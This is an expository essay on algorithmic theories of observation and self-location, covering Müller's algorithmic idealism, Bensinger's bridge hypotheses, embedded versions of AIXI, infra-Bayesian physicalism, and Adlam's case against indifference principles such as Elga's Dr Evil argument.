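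Müller proves that in the bit model the two probabilities converge as Bob learns more. They are already close if the shortest description of Bob's state is much longer than the shortest program for how his state develops in your world. McQueen and Müller expect this to hold for the conscious agents we usually meet, because a brain full of memories contains enough information to infer the laws around it by universal induction. The two probabilities aren't guaranteed to match for simpler systems.

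It can also fail if someone interferes. In Müller's example, a computer on your desk simulates a world in which Charlie lives, and you put a pink rabbit next to her house. The Charlie on your screen will soon be very surprised. But the rabbit isn't in Charlie's self state, so her chances remain those of a world without rabbits, and she will most probably never see one. Müller calls the surprised being on your screen a *probabilistic changeling*. He earlier called such beings probabilistic zombies, but he thinks the changeling may be just as conscious as Charlie was.

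By the same reasoning, switching off an isolated simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected. Their next states still have the same chances, although no computer represents them any more. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) describes observers who meet, share a world for a while and then part. Müller therefore accepts Restriction A for several agents and tries to remove it only for a single agent.

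### Duplication without counting copies

A person about to be copied is such a single agent. McQueen and Müller discuss a case in which a machine duplicates Alice, then duplicates everyone who results, for n rounds in total. At the end there are 2^n agents, and each remembers being Alice. If x is her state at the start and y is one of the final states, her chance of ending up in y is the probability of y given x under the universal prior. The calculation doesn't use the number of copies.

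This can give very different results from equal credence. Suppose one copy wakes up in a room that can be described in ten additional bits, given Alice's memories. A thousand other copies each experience noise, in the form of a different string of 1,000 random bits. Under equal credence, Alice should expect noise with probability 1000/1001. In the bit model, the room has a probability of roughly 2^-10, and the thousand strings of noise have a combined probability of roughly 2^-990. These add up to only about 0.001. Most of the remaining probability belongs to other experiences, so Alice will probably have one that none of the copies in the laboratory has.

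The rule is much less informative for Freya, whose two rooms differ only in colour. By definition, the bit model predicts only what holds for every universal machine. Some machines make blue more probable and others green, so the model doesn't give her a specific probability. McQueen and Müller recommend choosing a machine long before the experiment and updating on everything one learns. This is sensible, but her probability may still depend on the machine she chose.

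The bit model can't represent her whole experiment. Each string in the model has exactly one predecessor, so an agent never forgets anything, but the experimenters erase both Freyas' memories and merge them into one person. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of the article in *Foundations of Physics*, calls this the *erasure problem*. Müller is looking for a model that allows forgetting and in which versions of the theorems still hold. He suggests that in such a model an observer who loses most of their memories may fall out of one world and later find themselves in another.

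The philosopher Kelvin McQueen wrote his paper with Müller as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out their disagreement together. McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, asks what the chances are chances of. If a self moves from one state to the next, then after a duplication it moves into only one of the copies, and the others seem to be uninhabited. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them. Continuity in space and time can't do this, because the states aren't in space and time. Similarity doesn't settle which state comes next, since reading the next sentence and rereading this one would both follow naturally from your present state.

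Müller replies that all the copies are equally conscious and that his theory doesn't need a concept of the self. He considers "What will happen to me next?" a basic question, and argues that physicists also use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. Some copies will have unusual experiences and reject the theory, but he points out that you are very unlikely to become one of them.

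The comparison with quantum theory is weaker than it looks, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and compare the frequencies with the predictions. After a duplication, all the copies exist, and we can't call some of them unusual without already using the chances in question. Müller largely concedes this, listing the interpretation of the chances as a valid objection that requires further work.

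### Does finding other people count against the prior?

A prior centred on one observer's data may seem to favour a universe made for that observer, perhaps one where the laws mention the observer's position and most of space is empty. But the known laws don't single out anyone's position, and the universe contains billions of other observers. It also contains a brain for each of us that seems to carry exactly our own thoughts. Critics consider this a remarkable coincidence if the observer was supposed to stand outside the world. Someone who puts the prior on whole worlds, and then conditions on the existence of observers, would expect all these features.

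How much this counts against the Cartesian approach depends on which programs for a person's data are shortest. If the shortest ones simulate a world with simple laws and then read the data from a brain, the existence of that brain is no surprise. Nor is the existence of other people, because laws that produce one brain will easily produce more. A program that left the other people out would need extra instructions to print everything they say to that person.

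On the other hand, a world with only one observer in an obvious place would need a shorter location program. If Hutter's estimate of 111 bits for a person's location is right, such a world would be more probable than ours as long as its laws were less than 111 bits longer. Nobody knows whether such laws exist, so the evidence from other minds doesn't yet refute a prior over data.

The objection is more serious for AIXI. It could discover a machine in its environment that seems to calculate all its actions. But AIXI treats its actions as inputs and never assigns them probabilities, so the discovery can't lead it to conclude that the machine chooses them. A Solomonoff predictor whose data include its own behaviour doesn't have this limitation.

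Müller rejects the charge of solipsism for a different reason. He holds that all self states exist as mathematical objects, so he considers it ill-defined to ask how many agents there are, and he calls his view "maximally non-solipsistic". This alone does little to answer the charge, because your friend's self state would exist in this sense even if you had never met anyone. The theorem about matching probabilities is a stronger reply. If it applies to your friend, what you see her experience is a reliable guide to what the pattern in her brain will experience.

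### What fixes the encoding?

The theory assigns chances to strings, so one would like to know which string represents which state of a person. Müller compares the choice of encoding to the choice of coordinates in general relativity, which doesn't affect the predictions. In the bit model, one may replace an encoding with any other, provided that a computer can translate between them in both directions and each state keeps the same two possible successors. For example, one may swap all zeros and ones.

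This condition also allows stranger encodings. Suppose 1 stands for red during the first 1,000 moments and for blue after that. If Bob has seen red 1,000 times, his string is 1,000 ones under both the old and the new encoding. On a typical machine, the most likely next symbol is another 1, which means red under the old encoding and blue under the new one. The disagreement is temporary, because describing the switch takes only a few bits, which further data soon outweigh. But the model doesn't predict a color for the next observation until someone decides that 1 will keep its meaning, which is a matter of translation.

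McQueen and Müller defend the focus on long strings by noting that physicists call a quantity "small" without defining it exactly and still calculate successfully. This defence works for the theorems about emergent worlds, which concern large amounts of data, but it doesn't help Freya, who wants to know about a single colour.

Changing what one encodes is also different from changing the encoding. *Law without law* describes an observer's state as something like a complete scan of a brain, and asks where the brain's boundaries are and how detailed the scan should be. Müller answers that the theory doesn't need to settle this, since every string is a self state with its own chances. But the insect's chance of falling depends on whether its state includes the nerve signals from the edge of the table. McQueen raises the same problem for people, who know only the conscious part of their state,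 and the paper accepts that Müller still has to explain how they should form expectations from that part. Likewise, scanning Bob's brain alone and scanning it together with his chair produce different strings. Müller's postulate gives chances for both, but Bob would have to know which string he is to use them.

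## Bridge hypotheses for a reasoner that is part of the world

If the shortest program for Bob's data simulates a physical world, that program contains the translation from brain states to colours but doesn't mark it as a translation. Rob Bensinger argues that a reasoner should state the translation explicitly and treat it as a belief that may be wrong, because the reasoner's eyes, memory and processor are part of the world it is trying to predict. *Naturalized induction* is the project of describing ideal learning for such a reasoner. In *Naturalized Induction* (2020), a collection of his earlier posts, Bensinger asks for an algorithm that makes accurate predictions from data while treating itself, its inputs and its conclusions as reducible to the physical things it believes in.

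### Cai's colours and tiles

Bensinger's example is Cai, an imaginary reasoner that sees a sequence of colours:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai sees colours in groups of four, each cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M), and wants to predict the next four. It starts out believing that it is the black tile at the centre of a closed three-by-three grid. Each tile is white, black or grey, and fixed laws determine its next state from its own state and those of its neighbours, not counting diagonals. Cai guesses that each group of four colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

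The third group is puzzling. The north looks cyan there, although it looks yellow in the groups before and after. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit all sixteen colours:

| | Laws for the tiles | Link between tiles and colours |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white one. | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. |
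| Hypothesis B | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades. Nothing else changes. | The same, except that grey tiles to the north look cyan. |

Under hypothesis A, the northern tile really turned black. Under hypothesis B, it was grey, and Cai perceives grey differently in that direction. The two hypotheses differ on the present state of the grid and on the colours Cai will see later.

The right-hand column contains *bridge hypotheses*, which are uncertain beliefs about which physical states go with which data. A complete hypothesis is a pair of a world w and a bridge b. Given data d, its probability is

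P(w, b | d) ∝ P(w) · P(b | w) · P(d | w, b).

Suppose that B's laws are 30 bits shorter than A's and B's bridge is 10 bits longer. Under Hutter's rule of adding the lengths of the two programs, every bit counts equally, so B is 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as A. If one bit in the bridge instead counted as much as four bits in the laws, A would be 2^10 times as probable as B.

Bensinger worries about how heavily to penalize complex bridge hypotheses relative to complex physical hypotheses. If the penalty is too small, a reasoner can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If it is too large, the reasoner will conclude that the physical world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, because the bridge is then trivial. The data don't determine the size of the penalty, so it is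 part of the prior.

Cai also needs a bridge to its own hardware. Its calculations are too complex for a single featureless tile, so its picture of itself must be wrong or incomplete. A computer could examine its own transistors under a microscope and find that each has a high or a low voltage, but it would still have to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. The designers could build in a fixed answer, but the computer could then not correct it if they had misunderstood the physics or if someone later replaced the transistors.

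The example leaves selection and weighting aside, because Cai starts with the belief that it is the central tile. In the comments on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, one of the posts in the collection, Bensinger acknowledges that knowledge of one's own position, including anthropic reasoning, does not seem to be a solved problem.

### Damage and new parts

A bridge has to cover circumstances the reasoner has never been in. Suppose hypothesis B is true and Cai is about to replace the sensor that faces north. "Grey tiles to the north look cyan" and "the present northern sensor shows grey as cyan" fit the data equally well, but they predict different things about what Cai will see through the new sensor. If Cai knows the sensor is a physical object with a certain structure, it has a reason to prefer the second. A Cartesian learner only compares the lengths of whole programs, and the first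 may be shorter because it leaves out the sensor.

After an ordinary replacement, a few wrong predictions would correct the mistake. Bensinger is more concerned about large changes. A mind that extends its visual cortex onto new hardware may have kinds of experience that its old framework for bridges can't describe.

Bensinger holds that a complete bridge hypothesis should specify which physical states correspond to no data at all, as in the extreme case of death. A reasoner can't update after dying, so it has to get this part right in advance.

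A Cartesian learner can learn from small accidents that its data depend on its hardware. If a scratch on the camera blurs the picture and a loose cable removes it, the learner gives more weight to programs in which the data depend on the camera and the cable. But no accident that the learner survives shows what happens after its processor is destroyed, and AIXI, the idealised agent from the previous section, can't even represent the loss of its ability to choose.

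Nate Soares's technical report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) examines the difficulties of formalising induction and interaction for agents inside their environments. Solomonoff and Hutter had already formalised similar problems for agents outside their environments. In Soares's induction problem, an agent uses its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. In the interaction problem, the agent must also achieve goals in that universe. One difficulty for agents inside their environments, which also arises in Bob and Sally's world, is that nobody can check a description of a universe against an observer's data without specifying where in that universe the data are.

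### Can a reasoner do without bridges?

Bensinger thinks a reasoner needs bridges even if it fully understands a purely physical world and its beliefs look like that world. He agrees that such a reasoner needn't believe in a fundamental division between mind and matter. But he argues that learning requires one process that delivers new information and another that this information changes. Cai's picture of the grid would stay fixed without the first process, and without the second it would see colours but expect nothing. If Cai had both but no bridge, it would discard the colours it saw instead of using them to update its beliefs about the grid.

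In the comments, one reader doubts that anyone should want to get rid of bridges, because the idea of a physical layer behind one's perceptions is so powerful. Another describes an agent that, unlike AIXI, which knows only its perceptions, knows only the world and represents every perception as a change in its model of the world. However, something has to determine which change a flash of cyan produces. If the designer determines it, the agent has a bridge that it can't revise. A third reader mentions a formalism that maps every hypothesis onto an innate model of reality. That model already contains the bridging rules, so the bridge is again in a part of the reasoner that doesn't learn.

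Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai made the more radical suggestion that updateless decision theory makes bridges unnecessary. An updateless reasoner, which the next section discusses, decides in advance what to do for every possible input, so it has no hypotheses to revise when an input arrives. Bensinger knew of no other candidate, but said he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge it. Such a reasoner may not need to believe that cyan means a black tile. But if it decides to bet on red whenever it receives a 1, it still has to predict where in the world something will receive a 1 and place the bet.

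### One prior for actions and percepts

AIXI predicts its percepts from its actions but does not predict the actions. The most direct way to make it part of its world is to put a single prior on both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to its whole history, a single string of alternating actions and percepts. A hypothesis gains weight when it has predicted the agent's actions well, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about its environment.

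People had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail even in a simple environment where every percept just repeats the preceding action. For one infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint prior gives to the correct next percept does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to all the percepts so far, given the actions, tends to zero. Under AIXI's usual prior, the latter probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

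The proof uses a sequence of actions constructed to defeat the prior, and no program can generate that sequence. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so the result doesn't show that the agent would behave badly in practice.

If one rescales the prior at every step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1, it eventually predicts every deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever the actions are. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right percept and the wrong one, so in the copying environment even the original prior comes to favour the right percept overwhelmingly over the wrong one. The probability missing from the original prior belongs to programs that stop. Whether the rescaled prior also learns environments that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They also have no guarantee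 that it learns quickly.

Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI can predict its own actions from a machine it finds in its environment that seems to calculate them. But it still plans as if it will choose the best available action at every later step. Even if its prior predicts that a blow to the machine will leave Joint AIXI repeating one action forever, it plans as if it could still choose freely after the blow.

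*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also studies agents that predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which combines the agent's policy with its environment, including any other agents. Convergence theorems for such predictions require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true universe must have a positive prior probability.

When two agents predict each other, it is hard to ensure that each agent's list of hypotheses includes the other's actual policy. Suppose the first agent's list lacks the second agent's policy. Adding it changes the first agent's beliefs and therefore its behaviour. The second agent's list may now lack the first agent's new policy, and adding that changes the second agent's behaviour in turn. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior exists that avoids this regress, and they call it the reflective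 universal inductor. It covers all computable universes, as well as universes whose inhabitants use the same prior.

A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because some of the code can serve for both. The prior therefore favours universes in which similar agents behave alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent with this prior expects an exact copy of itself to choose as it does, so it cooperates when playing against one.

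Neither approach identifies a body. Both start with a privileged stream of data, one agent's actions and percepts, and a hypothesis succeeds if it predicts that stream. Any location program and translation are hidden inside the hypothesis, as with Solomonoff's predictor. An agent that expects its copy to cooperate still hasn't learned which of the two it is.

Wyeth and Hutter mention one variant of AIXI that has a body. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring model an agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

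### Locating a reasoner by its program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesian physicalism* has a different starting point. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant for learners that can't assume their hypotheses include the true environment. A reasoner inside the world is always in this position, because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

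Kosoy and Appel's physicalism identifies a reasoner with a program G, which takes the reasoner's history so far as input and returns an action. "What am I seeing?" then becomes a question about the world, namely which inputs the world runs G on.

A hypothesis in this theory describes two things together:

- A *computational universe* y, which is a list of the outputs of all the programs under consideration. Most such lists are wrong, but a reasoner that hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which one is right.
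- A physical state x, which is a complete description of the physical universe. Each hypothesis can use its own terms for this, such as particles or fields.

The hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x). The reasoner judges each policy by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, without assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves. For technical reasons, the set also includes scaled-down distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1.

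The *bridge transform* adds a third item, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If a program has the same output in every universe in α, that output is *manifest* in the physical world, and the world has run the program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later post that revises the theory, illustrates this with the product of 7 and 9. If the answer is 16 in one computational universe in α and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody there has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

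The transform finds the admissible sets α with a test. Take a proposed distribution over triples (y, α, x), where y is always a member of α. Then:

1. Choose any rule s that replaces each computational universe y with another one, s(y), or leaves it as it is.
2. Apply the rule and leave α and x unchanged. Delete the cases in which s(y) is not in α.
3. Drop α and check whether the resulting distribution over pairs belongs to the original hypothesis.

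The proposed distribution passes if the answer is yes for every rule s. This means the hypothesis must still allow the outcome after any change to the results of calculations that the physical facts leave open.

### A program and a physical bit

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of one bit. On the first hypothesis, the bit copies the program's output, so the only possible (output, bit) pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and these can have any probabilities. On the second, the bit is 0 whatever the program outputs, so the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 0).

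Suppose the output and the bit are both 0. If the world has not run the program, α is {0, 1}, so the test lets us change the output to 1. This gives the pair (1, 0), which the copying hypothesis forbids, so this case fails. If the world has run the program, α is {0}. Changing the output to 1 then leads outside α, so step 2 deletes the case, and this possibility passes because an empty remainder is always allowed. On the copying hypothesis, the world must therefore have run the program.

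If the bit is always 0, the pair (1, 0) is allowed, so the world may not have run the program. But α = {0} passes the test here too:

| Hypothesis | The world runs the program | The world doesn't run it |
|---|---|---|
| The bit copies the output | possible | impossible |
| The bit is always 0 | possible | possible |

The transform can therefore establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel intended this. A closer look at the world might reveal small details that do depend on the program.

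Noisy copying falls between these cases. If the bit matches the output with probability 0.9 whichever output is correct, the two distributions for the bit overlap by 0.2, so the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 0.2.

The same test applies to Bob. Suppose that when he sees red, he raises his hand if G returns "up" for the input red, and otherwise keeps it down. The position of his hand depends on G's output for this input, so the world runs G on red. This conclusion doesn't require coordinates for Bob's brain, and it is the same whether one considers his brain alone or together with his chair, because the transform identifies which programs run, not which objects run them. Testing what depends on an output also gives the theory a reply to the claim, examined in a later section, that every object implements every computation.

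Kosoy and Appel count a history as real only if the world also runs G on each earlier part of it. A being that wakes up with memories of experiences nobody had doesn't meet this condition. They add the condition because learning requires trusting one's memory, and they describe the definition as tentative.

### Why one distribution is not enough

The transform stops being useful when an ordinary probability distribution replaces the set. Suppose again that the bit is always 0, but the hypothesis now consists of a single distribution (and its scaled-down versions), which gives probability 1/2 to (0, 0) and 1/2 to (1, 0). If the world doesn't run the program, the test lets us change every output to 1. All the probability is then on (1, 0), but the hypothesis gives this pair only 1/2, so the proposal fails even though the bit has nothing to do with the program.

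Mixed proposals do no better. Let u be the probability that the world doesn't run the program, and let r0 and r1 be the probabilities that it runs the program and gets 0 or 1. Changing every output to 1 shows that u + r1 can be at most 1/2, and changing every output to 0 shows the same for u + r0. Adding the two inequalities gives 2u + r0 + r1 ≤ 1. Since u + r0 + r1 = 1, u must be 0, so the world certainly runs the program.

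The distribution assigns probability one half to the program outputting 1, and the test treats this as a fact that has to stay true. Asking whether the world runs a program only makes sense if one's uncertainty about the output cannot be expressed as a probability. For example, the answer is always yes when the program is 2 + 2.

### What physicalism changes

Kosoy and Appel give the example of someone covering an agent's camera with a towel. A Cartesian learner describes the world through its own data, so "all my pixels are black" is a short expression. The learner can therefore easily hypothesize that physics works as usual until its pixels go black, and that everything changes afterwards. In terms of particles, the camera is a complicated object with no special role, so a law that made an exception for it would be very long. Physicalism therefore gives such hypotheses little weight.

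A defender of Solomonoff's method can reply that the convergence theorem limits the errors made while learning a location program. Kosoy and Appel answer that this limit applies to errors in prediction, and that an agent can make far more mistakes when it has to act. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right n-bit password may need about 2^n attempts.

A physicalist reasoner can also use its own existence as evidence, whereas a Cartesian one takes its existence for granted. If the world never runs G under a hypothesis, the reasoner has nothing to decide there, so the hypothesis doesn't influence its actions. Hypotheses on which G probably runs have more influence. But if a world contains so many copies that G runs on nearly every input, the choice of policy usually makes little difference there, and the hypothesis loses influence. This resembles a preference for worlds that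 contain you, but it works through decisions, and the number of copies doesn't multiply a world's probability as it does in SIA.

As a check, Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory can reproduce the Cartesian evaluation of policies for an agent with a clear boundary. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't simulate itself. If it does, a physicalist agent should expect to experience the simulations too.

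### Copies and preferences

Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't assign weights to an observer's copies. If Freya wakes up in both a blue room and a green room, the world runs her program on both inputs, and the theory gives no probability for "I will see blue". The original version does specify how a selfish reasoner evaluates the situation. If the blue room has a loss of 10 and the green room a loss of 0, the total loss is 0 because only the best-off copy counts, whereas equal weights would give 5. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a reasoner who still wants to predict which copy "I" will be may need an additional theory.

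The rule about the best-off copy is one case of a more general restriction. Suppose a program simulates a life of misery, and the reasoner's loss is 10 if the world runs the program and 0 if not. On the hypothesis that the physical bit is always 0, the possibility that the program runs and the possibility that it doesn't both pass the test. The reasoner assumes the worst and expects a loss of 10, although nothing in the world depends on the program. It would expect the same loss if the loss were 10 whether or not the program ran, so its wish to avoid the misery makes no difference.

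In general, only *monotone* preferences have an effect, meaning preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse. If a selfish reasoner can have just two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, then having neither must be its worst outcome and having both its best. Death is therefore the worst thing that can happen to it, and an additional copy of it can never do harm. For a reasoner that cares about everyone, the destruction of the universe is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, however terrible life is there.

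One reader asked how such a theory could describe human beings, who can easily imagine things worse than death. Kosoy said that she didn't know. With Appel, she had listed several possibilities:

- People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no reason to make them so.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- A reasoner may never be certain that death is the end, so that what looks like a preference for death is really a belief about what follows it.
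- One may have to accept the restriction.

The third possibility explains away a preference that many people would say on reflection they have, and the fourth implies that they are mistaken. The first two are more plausible, but either would mean the theory is incomplete.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* repairs the formalism with a conservative bridge transform. Of the distributions that pass the test, it keeps those that make the fewest facts manifest, then adds whatever is needed to form a proper hypothesis. If the bit is always 0, the conservative transform implies that the world doesn't run the program. A preference against the program running then matters, and a selfish reasoner with several copies no longer has to consider only the best-off one.

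The repair has a drawback, which the post illustrates with an example much like this one. Suppose the reasoner narrows its hypothesis by adding that the program's output is 1, which leaves only the pair (1, 0). Changing the output to 0 now violates the hypothesis, so a reasoner using the conservative transform concludes that the world runs the program. The transform ruled this out before the hypothesis was narrowed, so more information has introduced a new possibility, which can't happen with the original transform. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar shortcut and expected it to interfere with learning. No one knows whether it does, because neither version yet has a theory of learning with proven limits on how much a physicalist reasoner loses while it learns about its world.

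The example also raises the question of whether it is an objective fact that the world runs a given program. The physical bit is 0 throughout, and only the hypothesis has changed. Kosoy and Appel reply that a reasoner that has learned an output is itself part of the universe, so its knowledge leaves a physical trace. This reply is convincing for outputs the reasoner has worked out, but a hypothesis can also assert an output that nobody has calculated. Kosoy and Appel leave the general question open.

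Another reader asked what the physical states contribute, since the transform's final result concerns only computations. Kosoy answered that they matter for the prior, because simple physical laws should make a hypothesis more probable. She added that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without the physical states, though not without the bridge transform. The original theory assumes these states are classical. Later work extends it to quantum mechanics, but several of its proofs rely on monotonicity, so it isn't clear how much of that work still holds after the repair.

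### What each approach derives and what it assumes

| Approach | Selection | Weighting | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's bridge hypotheses | Assumed: Cai starts as the central tile | None | Learned from data, given a prior over bridges |
| Joint AIXI | Assumed: one stream of actions and percepts | None between copies | Learned, but hidden inside the programs |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Assumed: one stream of actions and percepts | None between copies | Learned, but hidden inside the programs |
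| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Derived from the hypothesis, once G is given | None; the original version counts only the best-off copy | The transform finds the inputs on which G runs; the format of G's inputs is assumed |

G, the reasoner's source code, is the hardest input for a person to supply. Kosoy and Appel assume that a reasoner has access to its own source code, which is reasonable for a computer program but not for Bob. He could describe himself as a program that raises a hand on seeing red, but a simple machine in the next room may run that program too. If he describes himself as a program that includes all his memories, perhaps only his own brain runs it. He can use the transform to find red among the inputs of either program, but he first has to decide which program he is.

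## The case against probabilities of location

Infra-Bayesian physicalism assigns no weights to Freya's two copies, which is a gap only if correct weights exist. Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, argues that they don't. She thinks that once all the facts about a world are settled, any consistent way of dividing your credence among the observers you could be is as rational as any other. She mainly argues against the principle of indifference, which Elga defends in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* using a story about a supervillain.

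Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a fortress on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has created a duplicate of him, named Dup, in a replica of the fortress. Dup always has the same experiences as Dr Evil, so he is reading the message too. If Dup doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil, and that he ought to surrender.

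Dr Evil can't use his memories of growing up as an evil mastermind to work out whether he is Dr Evil or Dup, because he knows that Dup has the same memories and that Dup's are misleading. Elga's principle compares only observers in the same world, so it doesn't require you to take seriously the idea that nothing exists except one deluded brain in a vat.

To show that the two credences must be equal, Elga describes a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. Both men wake up in the same subjective state. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

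1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, it should still be 10%, because the duplication happens either way.
3. On the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should also be 10%.

By Claims 2 and 3, the ratio of the probability of "heads and Al" to that of "tails and Al" is the same as its ratio to that of "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally probable, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" then has a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al.

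Elga supports the third claim with a variant in which only one man wakes up, Al on heads and the duplicate on tails, while the other stays in a coma. He argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should be 10%. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this reasoning is circular, because one of its steps is justified only if we already assume indifference. If Al instead gave himself a 90% chance of being Al on either outcome, he would have a credence of 9% in each of "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate", and his credence in heads under the third supposition would be 50% rather than 10%.

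Elga himself dislikes one consequence of his view, that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his fortress with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as him and each to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions.

### Pure and superficial self-location

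Adlam's argument rests on the difference between superficial doubts about location, where the possible locations are in different possible worlds, and pure ones, where they are in the same world. When someone wakes without an alarm clock and wonders what time it is, their body's need for sleep determined when they woke, and a friend who knows their habits could assign the same probabilities to the possible times. No such process put Dr Evil in one body rather than the other.

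Adlam illustrates the boundary between pure and superficial doubt with a thought experiment. Researchers make two copies of a woman, destroy the original, and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Neither copy has seen her hair yet. Each copy's doubt about her hair colour is pure only if the description of the world already specifies everything else, for example that the copy on the left has blue hair. If exactly one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, the copy with sore eyes still doesn't know her hair colour, but her doubt is now superficial because she is wondering which dye stings, and a chemist could tell her that.

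A meaningless difference would have the same effect. Suppose each copy turns over a card with a random number between one and a million, and one of them sees 493,021. She can now ask whether the blue-haired or the green-haired copy drew that number. Because the draw was random, Adlam's own standard for superficial cases gives each a probability of one half (ignoring the tiny chance that both drew it). Yet Adlam allows the copy to be 90% confident that she has blue hair before she turns the card over, even though she knows that any number will bring her to one half. Neal's rule had the same defect in the example with the red and blue lamps. Adlam can reply that the question changed when the copy turned over the card, but it is hard to see why a random number should make a particular credence compulsory.

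### Bets and goals

In Bostrom's thought experiment *Dungeon*, a hundred prisoners each occupy a cell. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and each prisoner has to guess the colour of his own. Bostrom recommends a 90% credence in blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90% of them win, and if they all held any other credence, a bookmaker could guarantee himself a profit from the group.

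Adlam asks why a prisoner should care about the group. Suppose you give observer i a weight c_i in your concerns, and W(i) is what that observer wins if everyone follows your strategy. You want to maximise

Σ c_i · W(i).

The best strategy is the one that someone with a credence of c_i/Σc in being observer i would choose. The credences therefore only restate the goal, and no experiment could improve them. Ordinary gambling is different, because a dice player who wants to win as much as possible still has to find out how often each number comes up.

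Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Five copies of you are randomly given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers. On waking, each must bet on their own number before learning anything about their weight. If you care equally about all five, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If you care about them in proportion to their mass, they should bet on 10. Likewise, if you decide to ignore the winnings of Boltzmann brains, which vanish before they can spend anything, you will always bet that you aren't one.

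The argument works less well for selfish people. Dr Evil wants to avoid being tortured and cares about nobody else. To express this as weights, he would have to put all the weight on whichever of Dr Evil and Dup he is, but he doesn't know which he is. Adlam is right that no series of bets could teach him the answer, because anyone we could follow from one bet to the next would have a history that identified them, and the doubt would no longer be pure. This shows that bets can't test his credence, but it doesn't show that the credence is really a degree of concern for two people.

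### How to divide up the possibilities

Elga's principle resembles an older one, that without relevant evidence one should assign all possibilities equal probability. The usual objection to the older principle, known as *Bertrand's paradox*, is that the resulting probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities, and there is generally more than one way to list them.

Adlam uses the example of a needle that falls on a wooden floor. If the boards are as wide as the needle is long, the chance that the needle crosses a crack equals the distance it spans across the boards divided by the width of a board. If every angle is equally likely, the average chance is 2/π, or about 64%. If every distance from zero to a full width is equally likely, it is 50%. Experiments can show which assumption is right. A person who drops the needle blindly favours no direction, so treating all angles as equally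 likely gives the right result. Someone who aims at the cracks needs a different assumption.

Credence can be divided among the five copies equally or in proportion to their mass. The heaviest copy gets 1/5 under the first division and 10/18 under the second. Adlam argues that nothing could show which division is right in this case, because no process chose which copy you would be. Weatherson (2005) makes two related complaints in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*: indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty, where one has no probabilities, with risk, where one has them, and they tend to give incoherent results in paradoxical cases.

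The philosopher David Builes replies that his version of the principle, *Center Indifference*, escapes the paradox because it specifies the list of possibilities, with one entry for each centred world. Adlam answers that the rule "every side of every die is equally likely" also specifies a list, but is false for loaded dice.

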